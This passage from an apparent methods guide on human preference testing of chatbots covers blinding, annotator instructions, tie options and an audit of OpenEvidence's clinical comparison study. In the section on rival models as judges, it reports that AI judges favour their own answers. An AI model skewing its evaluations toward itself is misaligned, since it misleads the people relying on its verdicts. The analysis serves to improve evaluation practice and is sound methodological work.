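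A small gap between right and wrong guessers doesn't prove that blinding worked either. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 members of the public and 23 therapists rate answers by therapists and chatbots. The researchers didn't mention AI when recruiting, and asked about the answers' sources only after participants had finished rating. Participants correctly identified both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time.

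Wang and colleagues compare the 45% to 60% rate of identifying both answers correctly with a chance rate of 16%, which assumes that people guess separately for each answer on a five-point scale. But someone who assumes that one answer is human and the other is AI, and picks at random, will get both right half the time. If participants assumed this, 45% to 60% is weak evidence that they could tell which was which.

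Members of the public who could tell the answers apart didn't rate them significantly differently from other participants (p = 0.267). Their odds of giving a rating more favourable to the chatbot were 0.80 times those of the others, but the 95% confidence interval (0.54 to 1.19) is wide enough to include both a sizeable bias against the chatbot and no bias.

If annotators have to guess after every verdict which system wrote which answer, they may start looking for clues. Wang and colleagues avoided this by asking later, but participants then had to reread the answers. A larger study could ask a random third of its annotators to guess after each verdict and check whether their verdicts produce different win rates from everyone else's. To learn whether knowing the source changes verdicts, the team has to assign source labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did.

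### What blinding costs

Hiding clues can also remove things that users care about, such as citations. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites its sources. OpenAI's researchers compared its answers with the most upvoted answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit answers seldom include citations, so the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new contractors who hadn't seen their detailed instructions.

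The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half. In a separate test where both sides kept their citations, annotators preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those written by people using the same browsing tool. Comparing the two figures doesn't show the effect of removing citations, because the opponents, judges and instructions also differed.

The researchers considered the second test more meaningful. In the first, removing the citations made it hard for annotators to check facts, and it didn't fully hide which answers came from WebGPT, because their style still differed from that of a Reddit post.

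Citations also affect which answers people prefer. On *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, users favoured answers whose citations were relevant and supported the claims. Users of *Search Arena* tended to favour answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the text. Removing citations prevents this bias towards quantity but also hides a valid reason to prefer one answer.

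*Search Arena* kept the citations in its answers, but each provider's citation style could reveal which system wrote an answer. The site therefore randomly showed answers in either a standard style or the provider's own, which let the researchers test whether the style affected votes or rankings. They found no significant effect.

The GPT-5 website went further and told both models to give short answers without formatting. Its creator, quoted by First AI Movers, said that "otherwise it's too easy to see which one is which". But in ordinary use, people would see each model's usual length and layout. A model that organises long answers well gets no credit for it in such a test, and one that handles the restriction badly may lose because of a problem its users would never see. Khan, who also asked for concise plain text, acknowledges that this may introduce bias.

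How much identifying formatting the team should remove depends on what the study compares. If it compares products, the team should keep each model's headings, lists and links, display them the same way for every model, and accept that some annotators will recognise the source. If it compares the content of the answers, the team can standardise the formatting more, but should check that the changes don't remove useful information.

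If both claims matter, the team can randomly assign annotators to see either the original or the stripped answers. The clinical study examined below similarly has text-only and with-citations arms. With 300 verdicts in each arm, the difference in win rates has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even a clear difference would combine two effects, because the original answers are easier to recognise and also read differently.

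## Writing the instructions for annotators

If the team only asks "Which is better?", each annotator decides how much accuracy, friendliness and detail should count, even when the models' names are hidden. Instructions can change those weights, and therefore which model wins.

Suppose a user asks how hot the middle of a roast chicken has to be before it's safe to eat. One chatbot replies with 150 friendly words about where to put the thermometer and how long to rest the bird, but gives the temperature as 60°C. The other just says 74°C, the minimum that US food-safety guidance recommends. An annotator scores each answer out of ten on three qualities, then averages its scores twice, first with equal weights and then with half the weight on correctness.

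| Answer | Correctness | Tone | Detail | Equal weights | Half on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, friendly, wrong | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Short, correct | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

If tone and detail have equal weight, the short answer wins when correctness counts for more than about 41% of the total. But an annotator who doesn't know the right temperature and doesn't look it up may give both answers the same score for correctness. The long answer then wins at any correctness weight below 100%.

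### What three teams told their annotators

LIMA asked annotators to imagine that they needed help with the question and to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs. The instructions didn't mention accuracy, safety or length, so an annotator who wanted a reassuring guide to roasting could reasonably choose the friendlier answer.

OpenAI's instructions for the final InstructGPT tests were much longer. Annotators had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions included examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, addresses the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Annotators could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The friendly chicken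 answer would lose under these rules, because its mistake could make someone ill.

When the same contractors produced InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training a model to put these first raised difficult design questions, such as when it should refuse a request. InstructGPT was therefore tested on a different order of priorities from the one used to train it. This probably made the test harder than it would have been under the training instructions, which makes InstructGPT's win a little more convincing.

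Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) took a third approach for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They collected about 233,000 comparisons from people in five countries to study how preferences differ. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", they told annotators to ignore what the company or other people might value, and even to avoid the influence of news and social media. An annotator who liked long, friendly answers was meant to choose them.

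### Personal taste or a shared standard

Annotators are asked to judge by their own taste in Community Alignment, and to apply a standard that OpenAI wrote in InstructGPT's final test. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive, and advises researchers to choose one and document the choice.

When annotators judge by their own taste, their verdicts support claims about people, such as "most British adults prefer our chatbot", provided the annotators resemble British adults. If they judge by a standard instead, and are able to apply it, the results support claims about the answers, such as "our chatbot's tax advice is more accurate". InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 shows that its answers were better by OpenAI's definition, but doesn't directly show which the public would choose.

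Annotators who disagree because their tastes differ can both be right, and the study should report the split. If they disagree while applying the same standard, one of them may have made a mistake or the instructions may be unclear.

LIMA combined the approaches. It asked annotators about their own needs, but only after a screening task that selected those with the highest agreement scores. Suppose 60% of candidates always prefer friendly answers and 40% always prefer terse ones. Those who prefer friendly answers agree with about 60% of the other candidates, and those who prefer terse answers agree with about 40%. If the team keeps the half with the highest agreement, everyone left prefers friendly answers, and a friendly chatbot's win rate against a terse one rises from 60% to 100%. Real preferences are less clear-cut, but the screening may have raised the agreement between LIMA's crowdworkers,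 which was 82%.

Dropping unusual verdicts has a similar effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five verdicts on each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed most, so a three-to-two split could become unanimous. That is reasonable for training data that should follow one standard, but in a test of taste it would hide real differences.

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because their rankings matched its researchers' own, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Screening this way suits a study in which annotators apply a set standard, but it isn't obvious that it helped. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% among contractors hired without screening.

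### What annotators reward when the choice is theirs

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions from the Vicuna set, varying the length and the deliberate mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji then asked 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with postgraduate degrees to choose the better answer or call a tie, and converted the verdicts into ratings on the scale that arenas use.

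| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Based on the crowdworkers' ratings, a long answer with major errors has a 58% chance of beating a short, correct one. Based on the experts' ratings, the short answer has a 69% chance of winning, though each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. Crowdworkers also rated bad grammar about as harshly as major factual errors, while experts rated the factual errors far more harshly.

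Rushing may explain part of the difference. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a judgment, but most adults need about 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers. The experts took about two minutes per comparison.

Annotators can also miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to answer either cautiously or with authority, without showing annotators this instruction. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

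| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The sample has about 60 answers per style, so the rise in the researchers' column could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, which fits what happened when Gudibande and colleagues showed crowdworkers fluent copies of ChatGPT.

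Telling annotators to check facts does little good if the pay doesn't cover the time it takes. These crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Annotators don't always prefer the warmer or longer answer. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive. In *HumT DumT* (2025), annotators compared ordinary answers with less human-like ones, and some called the ordinary ones "too friendly". They liked more information in fewer words, without pleasantries or follow-up questions. A developer therefore can't correct the scores afterwards by subtracting a fixed bonus for friendliness.

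Asking annotators what they value in general doesn't solve the problem either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rewarded in the PRISM dataset. The priorities matched the qualities people perceived in the answers, but on average they were almost unrelated to features measured from the text. Specific requests about length were a better guide to how much length affected people's choices. A team that cares about length should therefore mention it in the instructions rather than assume that annotators will count it as part of "quality".

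### How far instructions can change a verdict

Hosking and colleagues also had two groups score the overall quality of the same answers. One group gave only an overall score, using any criteria it liked. The other first checked each answer for a list of errors. In almost every case, the second group's overall scores followed the errors more closely.

The checklist also changed which model came first. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 on a five-point scale without it, but MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 when annotators used it. This change is expected because MPT had made fewer errors of most kinds, but the margins are small enough that chance could have reversed the order.

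In a more direct experiment, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to judge by a particular criterion, using a driving game instead of a chatbot (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). They showed people pairs of short clips in which a car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip may end with more points while the other shows better decisions, much as one chatbot answer may be more pleasant and the other more accurate.

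Changing only the question moved verdicts towards the chosen criterion, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some versions of the game. Training people to use the criterion worked much better, as did showing them the relevant calculations, which is like giving a chatbot annotator a verified answer to compare against. But when people had to apply their training in a new setting, their verdicts didn't follow one of the criteria at all, possibly because the task was too tiring.

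If chatbot annotators behave the same way, an instruction such as "accuracy matters most" will help less than a practice round or a list of checked facts. But practice on recipes may not prepare annotators to judge tax advice.

Small changes in wording can matter too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Across two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, average ratings differed by 17.7 points. Only one of the differences was statistically significant, and the survey varied the prompts, not the instructions. Still, a team could cheaply test two wordings of its own question on a few dozen people before the main study.

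### Offering a tie

The options under the question are part of the instructions. LIMA's middle option, "Neither is significantly better", took in mild preferences as well as true ties. A five-point scale keeps them apart. These are imaginary verdicts on a developer's model:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Developer's answer much better | 18% |
| Developer's answer slightly better | 12% |
| About equal | 8% |
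| Rival's answer slightly better | 22% |
| Rival's answer much better | 40% |

If LIMA's wording turns every slight preference into a tie, the model has 18% wins and 42% ties, a win-or-tie rate of 60%. If only "about equal" counts as a tie, the same opinions give 30% wins and 8% ties, a win-or-tie rate of 38%. Readers can calculate either rate if they have all five figures.

Removing the tie option makes annotators guess when they see no difference. This adds noise and pulls the win rate towards 50%, but it stops them from using ties to avoid a hard choice. A team that forces a choice can ask annotators afterwards how confident they were.

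Asking people to score each answer separately and comparing the scores later can produce many ties. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) did this with readers' ratings of fact-checking notes on the social network X. When the same person had rated an AI-written note and a human-written one on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%. The ties gave both a high win-or-tie rate, 86.8% for the AI notes and 84.2% for the human notes.

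A separate "both are bad" option is also useful because it lets the developer distinguish ties between two useless answers from ties between two excellent ones.

### Rating each quality separately

Asking annotators only which answer is better doesn't show why they preferred it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also had annotators rate each answer from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or made up facts. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates are more useful than the overall win rate to someone who wants reliable summaries.

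Models can also rank differently from one quality to another when annotators rate each quality separately. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) that in Prolific's HUMAINE test, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it interacted and 12th for trust, ethics and safety, though most verdicts on that last quality were ties.

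But a separate question about accuracy can't help annotators who don't spot the errors. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, crowdworkers rated short answers with major factual errors almost as high for accuracy as short, correct ones (955 to 963). The separate question helped GPT-4 much more. It rated long answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones when asked for one overall verdict (1206 to 1096), but below them when asked only about accuracy (993 to 1158).

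An annotator's general impression of an answer can also affect every rating. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Asking different people about each quality reduces this problem. If the same people must rate individual qualities and give an overall verdict, the order of the questions matters, because checking for errors first changes the verdict. A team that wants untutored preferences should ask for the overall verdict first.

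Some qualities are too vague to rate. OpenAI stopped asking InstructGPT's annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because they had to speculate about how someone might use the answer. OpenAI instead asked more specific questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

### Training rounds and attention checks

Community Alignment's annotators each completed ten practice tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant. If the prompt asked for a science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests.

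That works out at roughly one test per person, so few careless annotators could have failed twice during practice. Auditors also graded a sample of the annotators' written explanations, and a group could start the real work only when at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 people. Grading explanations suits a study of taste, because an annotator can give a careful reason for any preference. But everyone had to write in English, whatever language they were judging, which excluded people who couldn't.

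An annotator can pass an attention test by reading the answers without checking their accuracy. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, annotators scored answers to the wrong prompt lower more than 97% of the time, but crowdworkers in the same study missed most factual errors. A study about accuracy would do better to include answers with known mistakes and report how many of the mistakes annotators found.

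### When the instructions describe the developer's own model

Developers write instructions with a good answer in mind, and they have often trained their model to give that kind of answer, so the instructions can favor their model. For example, in LIMA's smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded answers on a six-point scale. To earn the top grade, an answer had to be easy to follow "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". LIMA's own training answers often used bulleted lists. The human annotators in the main comparison didn't see this scale, but if they had, they could have chosen a LIMA list over a rival's clear paragraph because of its format alone.

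For borderline cases, OpenAI instructed annotators to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This criterion is fair if customers want an assistant, but it subtly makes InstructGPT's purpose the standard for judging answers.

Even a neutral-sounding phrase can favour one style. Wu and Aji told their model judges to consider the "level of detail", and suggest that this encouraged the preference for long answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how features such as structure and length affect people's choices, but its instructions asked annotators to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made formatting matter more than it usually does. Arena can adjust for formatting after people vote, but a developer can avoid adding to the problem by leaving such phrases out.

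As a simple precaution, the developer can give someone outside the team the draft instructions and a few unlabelled answers from each model, and ask which model the wording seems to favour. In a larger study, the developer can randomly give half of the annotators a plain question and the other half the detailed instructions. Detecting a ten-point difference in win rate between the halves takes about 390 decided verdicts in each. If the developer's model wins only with the detailed instructions, the developer should say so next to the headline figure.

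### What to publish

- The full text that annotators saw, including examples and answer options, with the date of each change. OpenAI's instructions changed over the course of the InstructGPT project.
- Whether annotators were giving their own taste or applying a standard, and who wrote the standard.
- The training and screening tasks, the pass mark, the number of people who failed, and whether passing meant agreeing with staff.
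- The typical time spent on each comparison, the pay, and any reference answers or search tools.
- The share of verdicts for every option, before combining any of them.
- The results for each separately rated quality, and the number of known errors that annotators caught.
- The rules for discarding verdicts, and how many verdicts each rule removed.

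## Auditing a finished study: a clinical chatbot tested on its own users' questions

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that draws its answers from medical literature. In June 2026, 149 American physicians compared its answers with those of three general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, and another 389 on 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations. University researchers analysed the judgments.

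OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities the physicians rated. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three on the 620 questions.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
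| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

Each figure is an average over three opponents, so one weak opponent can raise it. A system that led GPT-5.5 by 40 points and each of the others by 17 would also show about +25. The figures come only from the 100 physicians who saw answers without citations. OpenEvidence appeared in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons, so its row is probably based on about 500 verdicts.

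### Who ran the study

On 12 June, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a study in which OpenEvidence did worse than general-purpose models. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that OpenEvidence approached a different group of researchers three days later and proposed another comparison. The company began emailing physicians on 16 June. Based on these dates, the second group had about a day to influence how the company collected the data.

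OpenEvidence planned the data collection with two of the researchers, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The company probably also drew the sample of questions and had them rewritten, since it carried out the data collection, but this isn't stated in the methods section. None of the paper's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence.

Three of the researchers wrote a statistical plan before anyone analysed the data, fixing the main comparison, the tests and the additional checks. One of them then ran the analysis with the systems' names replaced by codes. The codes can't have hidden much, since the survey deliberately showed OpenEvidence more often (742 times) than its three rivals (508 to 539 times each), so the written plan is a better safeguard than the codes. The researchers also published every question, answer and rating, along with their analysis code, so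 others can redo the work.

### The vendor's own questions

The questions date from 7 to 14 June, when physicians sent OpenEvidence millions of queries. The sampling rules excluded follow-up messages, questions in other languages, anything that might identify a patient, and tasks such as translation and summarising. The target was 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them containing information about a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded each question slightly to protect privacy.

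The study sampled equal numbers of questions from each specialty, so the overall result doesn't describe the average query. Taking 100 questions from each of 36 specialties should have produced 3,600, but the published set has 620 from 30 specialties. Many questions may have gone unjudged, since the physicians had time for only about ten comparisons each. Question counts for each step would have explained the gap, but the methods section doesn't give them.

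OpenEvidence had also already answered the original questions for the users who asked them. The tested version dates from 15 June, the day after the sampling week ended. Nothing suggests that the company tuned its system on that week's queries, and a day would have been very little time to do it. But unlike its rivals, the company had years of similar queries to learn from.

If testing on its own users' questions gave OpenEvidence an advantage, its lead should shrink on questions from elsewhere. Its win difference for accuracy was +14.1 on HealthBench (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3), which is 10.6 points lower than on the platform's questions (18.4 to 30.8). If the two results are treated as independent, the drop has a margin of error of about 12.6 points, so the true change could be anything from a rise of two points to a fall of 23. OpenEvidence's lead was also 1 to 12 points smaller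 on HealthBench for the other four qualities, but this adds only a little support because the same physicians rated all five qualities on the same pairs of answers.

HealthBench isn't neutral either, because OpenAI made it. GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy was −8.0 on HealthBench, compared with −21.1 on OpenEvidence's questions. This change could also be chance, but it is what one would expect if HealthBench suited OpenAI's model. In terms of the crossed design described earlier, the study has OpenEvidence's home prompts and one rival's, but no third source. OpenEvidence led on both. For a physician who asked an even mix of the two kinds of question, its lead on accuracy would be about 19 points.

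The researchers defend their choice of questions by arguing that most tests of medical AI use hypothetical or exam-style questions, while theirs are what physicians ask in practice. This is a good defence, because OpenEvidence's own log is the obvious source for testing how well the product serves its users. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 703,265 active users in June 2026, and that clinicians in the study had sent it 270 million queries since January 2024.

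But physicians choose which questions to send to OpenEvidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many physicians do the same, OpenEvidence's log underrepresents the questions they expect its rivals to answer better. The result would then be weak evidence about which single tool a hospital should buy for everything.

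The paper includes a random sample of 20 questions. Each is a single sentence, and the longest has about 30 words. One asks what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a mass. Only two or three seem to come from a particular patient's case, although half of the sampled questions were supposed to contain patient information. Physicians may have asked mostly short factual questions, or the rewording may have removed some of the detail.

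### The physicians

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the study. With a rate that low, self-selection could easily have skewed the sample. For example, physicians who like AI tools may have been more willing to spend an hour on them. If the emails carried the company's name, recipients could also have guessed whose product was being tested.

Of the 149 physicians, 78 (52.3%) had OpenEvidence accounts. The company had deliberately emailed both users and non-users. Users made up 42% of those emailed but were more likely to respond. With both display formats combined, the win difference on accuracy was +33.8 among users and +22.6 among physicians who had never had an account. The 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10, so it is probably real. Users may have recognised the style of the answers, or they may have signed up because they liked that kind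 of answer.

The panel had too many OpenEvidence users, but this made little difference to the overall result. According to Spichak, the company estimates that 40% of American physicians use its product. Weighting users and non-users to match that share gives +27.1, compared with +28.5 without weighting. Self-selection is a bigger worry because weighting can't fix it, and even the non-users chose to answer an email from OpenEvidence or its survey team.

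The study matched physicians to questions in their own specialty, so a dermatologist judged the dermatology answers. This is a strength, but it makes the judges less like the people who ask the questions, because clinicians often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty, according to Harvard Medical School. A cardiologist with a question about a rash may need more explanation than a dermatologist would. The researchers accept that matching may make the judgments of accuracy better but the judgments of clinical utility worse.

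It is less clear how carefully the physicians read. The analysis excluded verdicts that took under ten seconds, but each answer in the paper's example has more than 200 words, and nobody can read two of those and rate five qualities in ten seconds. The average time was nearly five minutes, but the standard deviation was 27 minutes, so a few people who left the page open must have raised the average a great deal. The median would have been a better measure of the typical time.

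### Citations and length

The survey hid the systems' names, randomised which answer came first and displayed both answers in the same format. It also randomly assigned each physician to see the answers with or without citations. The researchers based their main analysis on the version without citations because each system's choice and style of sources could reveal which system it was.

| Quality | Without citations | With citations |
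|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +46.2 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | +59.3 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +59.7 |

OpenEvidence's lead on every quality was larger when the answers included citations. This makes sense for verifiability, since good references make an answer easier to check. The 11-point rise for accuracy is harder to interpret, because the text of the answers was the same. The references may have helped physicians confirm correct claims, made the answers look more trustworthy, or revealed which answer was OpenEvidence's. The margin of error was about 10 points, so the rise could also be much smaller. Checking whether physicians could guess the source might have helped to separate these explanations, but the methods include no such check.

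The assignment of physicians to versions is also odd. They split 100 to 49, which would be very unlikely if each had an equal chance of seeing either version. The researchers may have intended a two-to-one split, or more physicians may have dropped out when they had citations to read. Uneven dropout would weaken the comparison, because the physicians who stayed might differ from those who left.

Answer length could also have affected the verdicts. GPT-5.5's win difference on accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Its overall results, −21.1 without citations and −15.3 with them, are much closer to the first figure, which implies that its answer was usually the shorter one. If it had written the longer answer half the time, with the same win difference in each case, it would have scored about −11. Length might therefore account for a good part of its deficit,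 though GPT-5.5 may also have written its longer answers to the questions it answered best.

Answer length alone doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead. Its win difference on accuracy was +35.9 when its answer was longer and still +17.2 when it was shorter. The difference on completeness depended more on length, falling from +54.6 to +12.1. A longer answer can be more complete, so correcting fully for length would be a mistake here.

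### What the five questions measured

The physicians rated each quality separately, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which is much more informative than LIMA's single question. But the physicians who saw no citations still had to say which answer had "more authoritative source material". They could judge this only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Yet OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this quality. The physicians' general liking for its answers probably raised its ratings on things they couldn't see, and may have raised its accuracy ratings too.

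The choice of qualities also suits OpenEvidence. Two of the five, source quality and verifiability, are strengths one would expect from a product built around medical literature. None of the five covers whether the answer is clear or quick to read.

Most of OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy came from physicians rating its answers "somewhat better" rather than "much better". If "somewhat better" ratings count as ties, its win difference on accuracy falls from +24.7 to +9.6. On clinical utility, it falls less, from +29.6 to +19.9.

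The researchers counted two physicians as agreeing if their ratings were within one step of each other, so "about equal" counted as agreeing with a mild preference for either answer. Two people choosing among the five options at random would agree 52% of the time by this rule.

### The rivals as judges

The researchers also had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini judge the same pairs with the names hidden. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often ranked the other three systems differently. They also tended to favour their own answers, especially on accuracy. Since all three judges were OpenEvidence's rivals, this bias worked against it, which makes their agreement on the winner more convincing. Answer length could still have helped OpenEvidence, since models and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer.

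Agreement on the winner is a weak test of a model judge when there are only four systems. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so a judge that picks the right winner but reverses the other three gets three pairs right and three wrong, for a tau of 0. Such a judge would not help a hospital choose between Claude and Gemini.

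The model judges were also more confident than the physicians. This may be partly because their prompt told them to use the full scale and to keep ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers". The paper describes no such instructions for the physicians.

Ansari and colleagues used the same 620 questions but left OpenEvidence out. Their eight model judges favoured their own answers, by margins ranging from 0.3 places for a Qwen model to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the five criteria from the prompt made no real difference. Answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, even after controlling for which model wrote them. The physician review is unfinished, so nobody yet knows how far experts would share that preference for length.

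### A study with the opposite result

The NYU study compared OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's AI search summaries. It used 500 medical exam questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of GPT. Its *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies, describes the third test in detail. Twelve physicians scored the answers, three per answer, without knowing which system wrote them. The general-purpose models averaged 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24.

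| | OpenEvidence's study | NYU's physician test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | OpenEvidence's users, plus HealthBench | Users of NYU's internal GPT |
| Physicians | 149 in 36 states, matched by specialty | 12, with no known matching |
| Task | Choose between two answers | Score each answer from 1 to 4 |
| Qualities | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity |
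| Access to OpenEvidence | Direct connection for software (an API) | Typed into the website by hand |

Each study took its questions from one side's service. NYU's clinicians had written theirs for a general-purpose chatbot, so the set may lack the lookups they would have done on OpenEvidence. The OpenEvidence study's lead author told Palmer that the choice of questions and the evaluation method might explain the disagreement. Eric Oermann, the senior author at NYU, said that his clinicians' questions were short and OpenEvidence's far longer. But the example questions in OpenEvidence's paper are one sentence long, so the difference in length probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

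The HealthBench results are more informative because both studies used that benchmark. OpenEvidence trailed on it in NYU's study and led in its own, so the source of the questions can't be the only reason the studies disagree. NYU had three general-purpose models grade the answers against OpenAI's criteria, while OpenEvidence had physicians choose between pairs of answers. The HealthBench questions weren't identical and the systems were different versions, but the judges and the scoring method are likely reasons for the disagreement.

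In NYU's physician test, OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84 out of 4. If its overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general-purpose models' overall scores but still below them. In optional comments on low-scoring answers, 13 of the physicians' 18 complaints about disorganised writing concerned OpenEvidence, but only 4 of the 20 factual errors they noted did. OpenEvidence's own study didn't ask about clarity, and it took the answers through the API partly to avoid formatting damage from copying them off the website. Together, these choices could remove much of the weakness that NYU found.

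A reviewer suggested that the NYU researchers match the systems' answers for length or format. They declined because layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. Their decision is reasonable for a comparison of products, provided the copied answers kept their formatting from the website.

The small number of physicians is a less likely explanation for the reversal. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. If each had been equally likely to rank them either way, all 12 would do so about once in 4,000 tries. But the 12 may share a preference that other physicians don't have, especially if they came from one institution, as the OpenEvidence study reports. Newer rivals don't explain the reversal either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when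 NYU last tested it, and June.

Both sides had interests at stake. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. The company claimed that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused to supply technology for NYU's own clinical AI. The team first submitted the paper in December 2025, and Oermann said they had disclosed their relevant interests.

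The cleanest way to settle the disagreement would be to have the same physicians judge new answers to both sets of questions, using the same version of each system throughout. OpenEvidence's questions are public, but NYU released only a sample of its own.

A third group, researchers in the ARISE network, has already used a source that belonged to neither side. They built a safety test called NOHARM from real consultations that doctors had sent to specialists. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. These results support the view that clinical tools have a real advantage on some medical tasks. But NOHARM measures harm rather than preference, and most of the severe errors were omissions, so it can't show which answers physicians would choose.

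OpenEvidence has since announced a new default model, as TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports. The June version had no number, so nobody can request it again. The company also said that clinical tools "should ultimately be judged" by the study's approach. If other vendors adopt it, each should test its product on questions from its rivals' users as well as its own.

### The audit table

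| Step | What the study did | What it means for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | One week of physicians' first questions to OpenEvidence | Fits the product's users better than physicians' questions in general |
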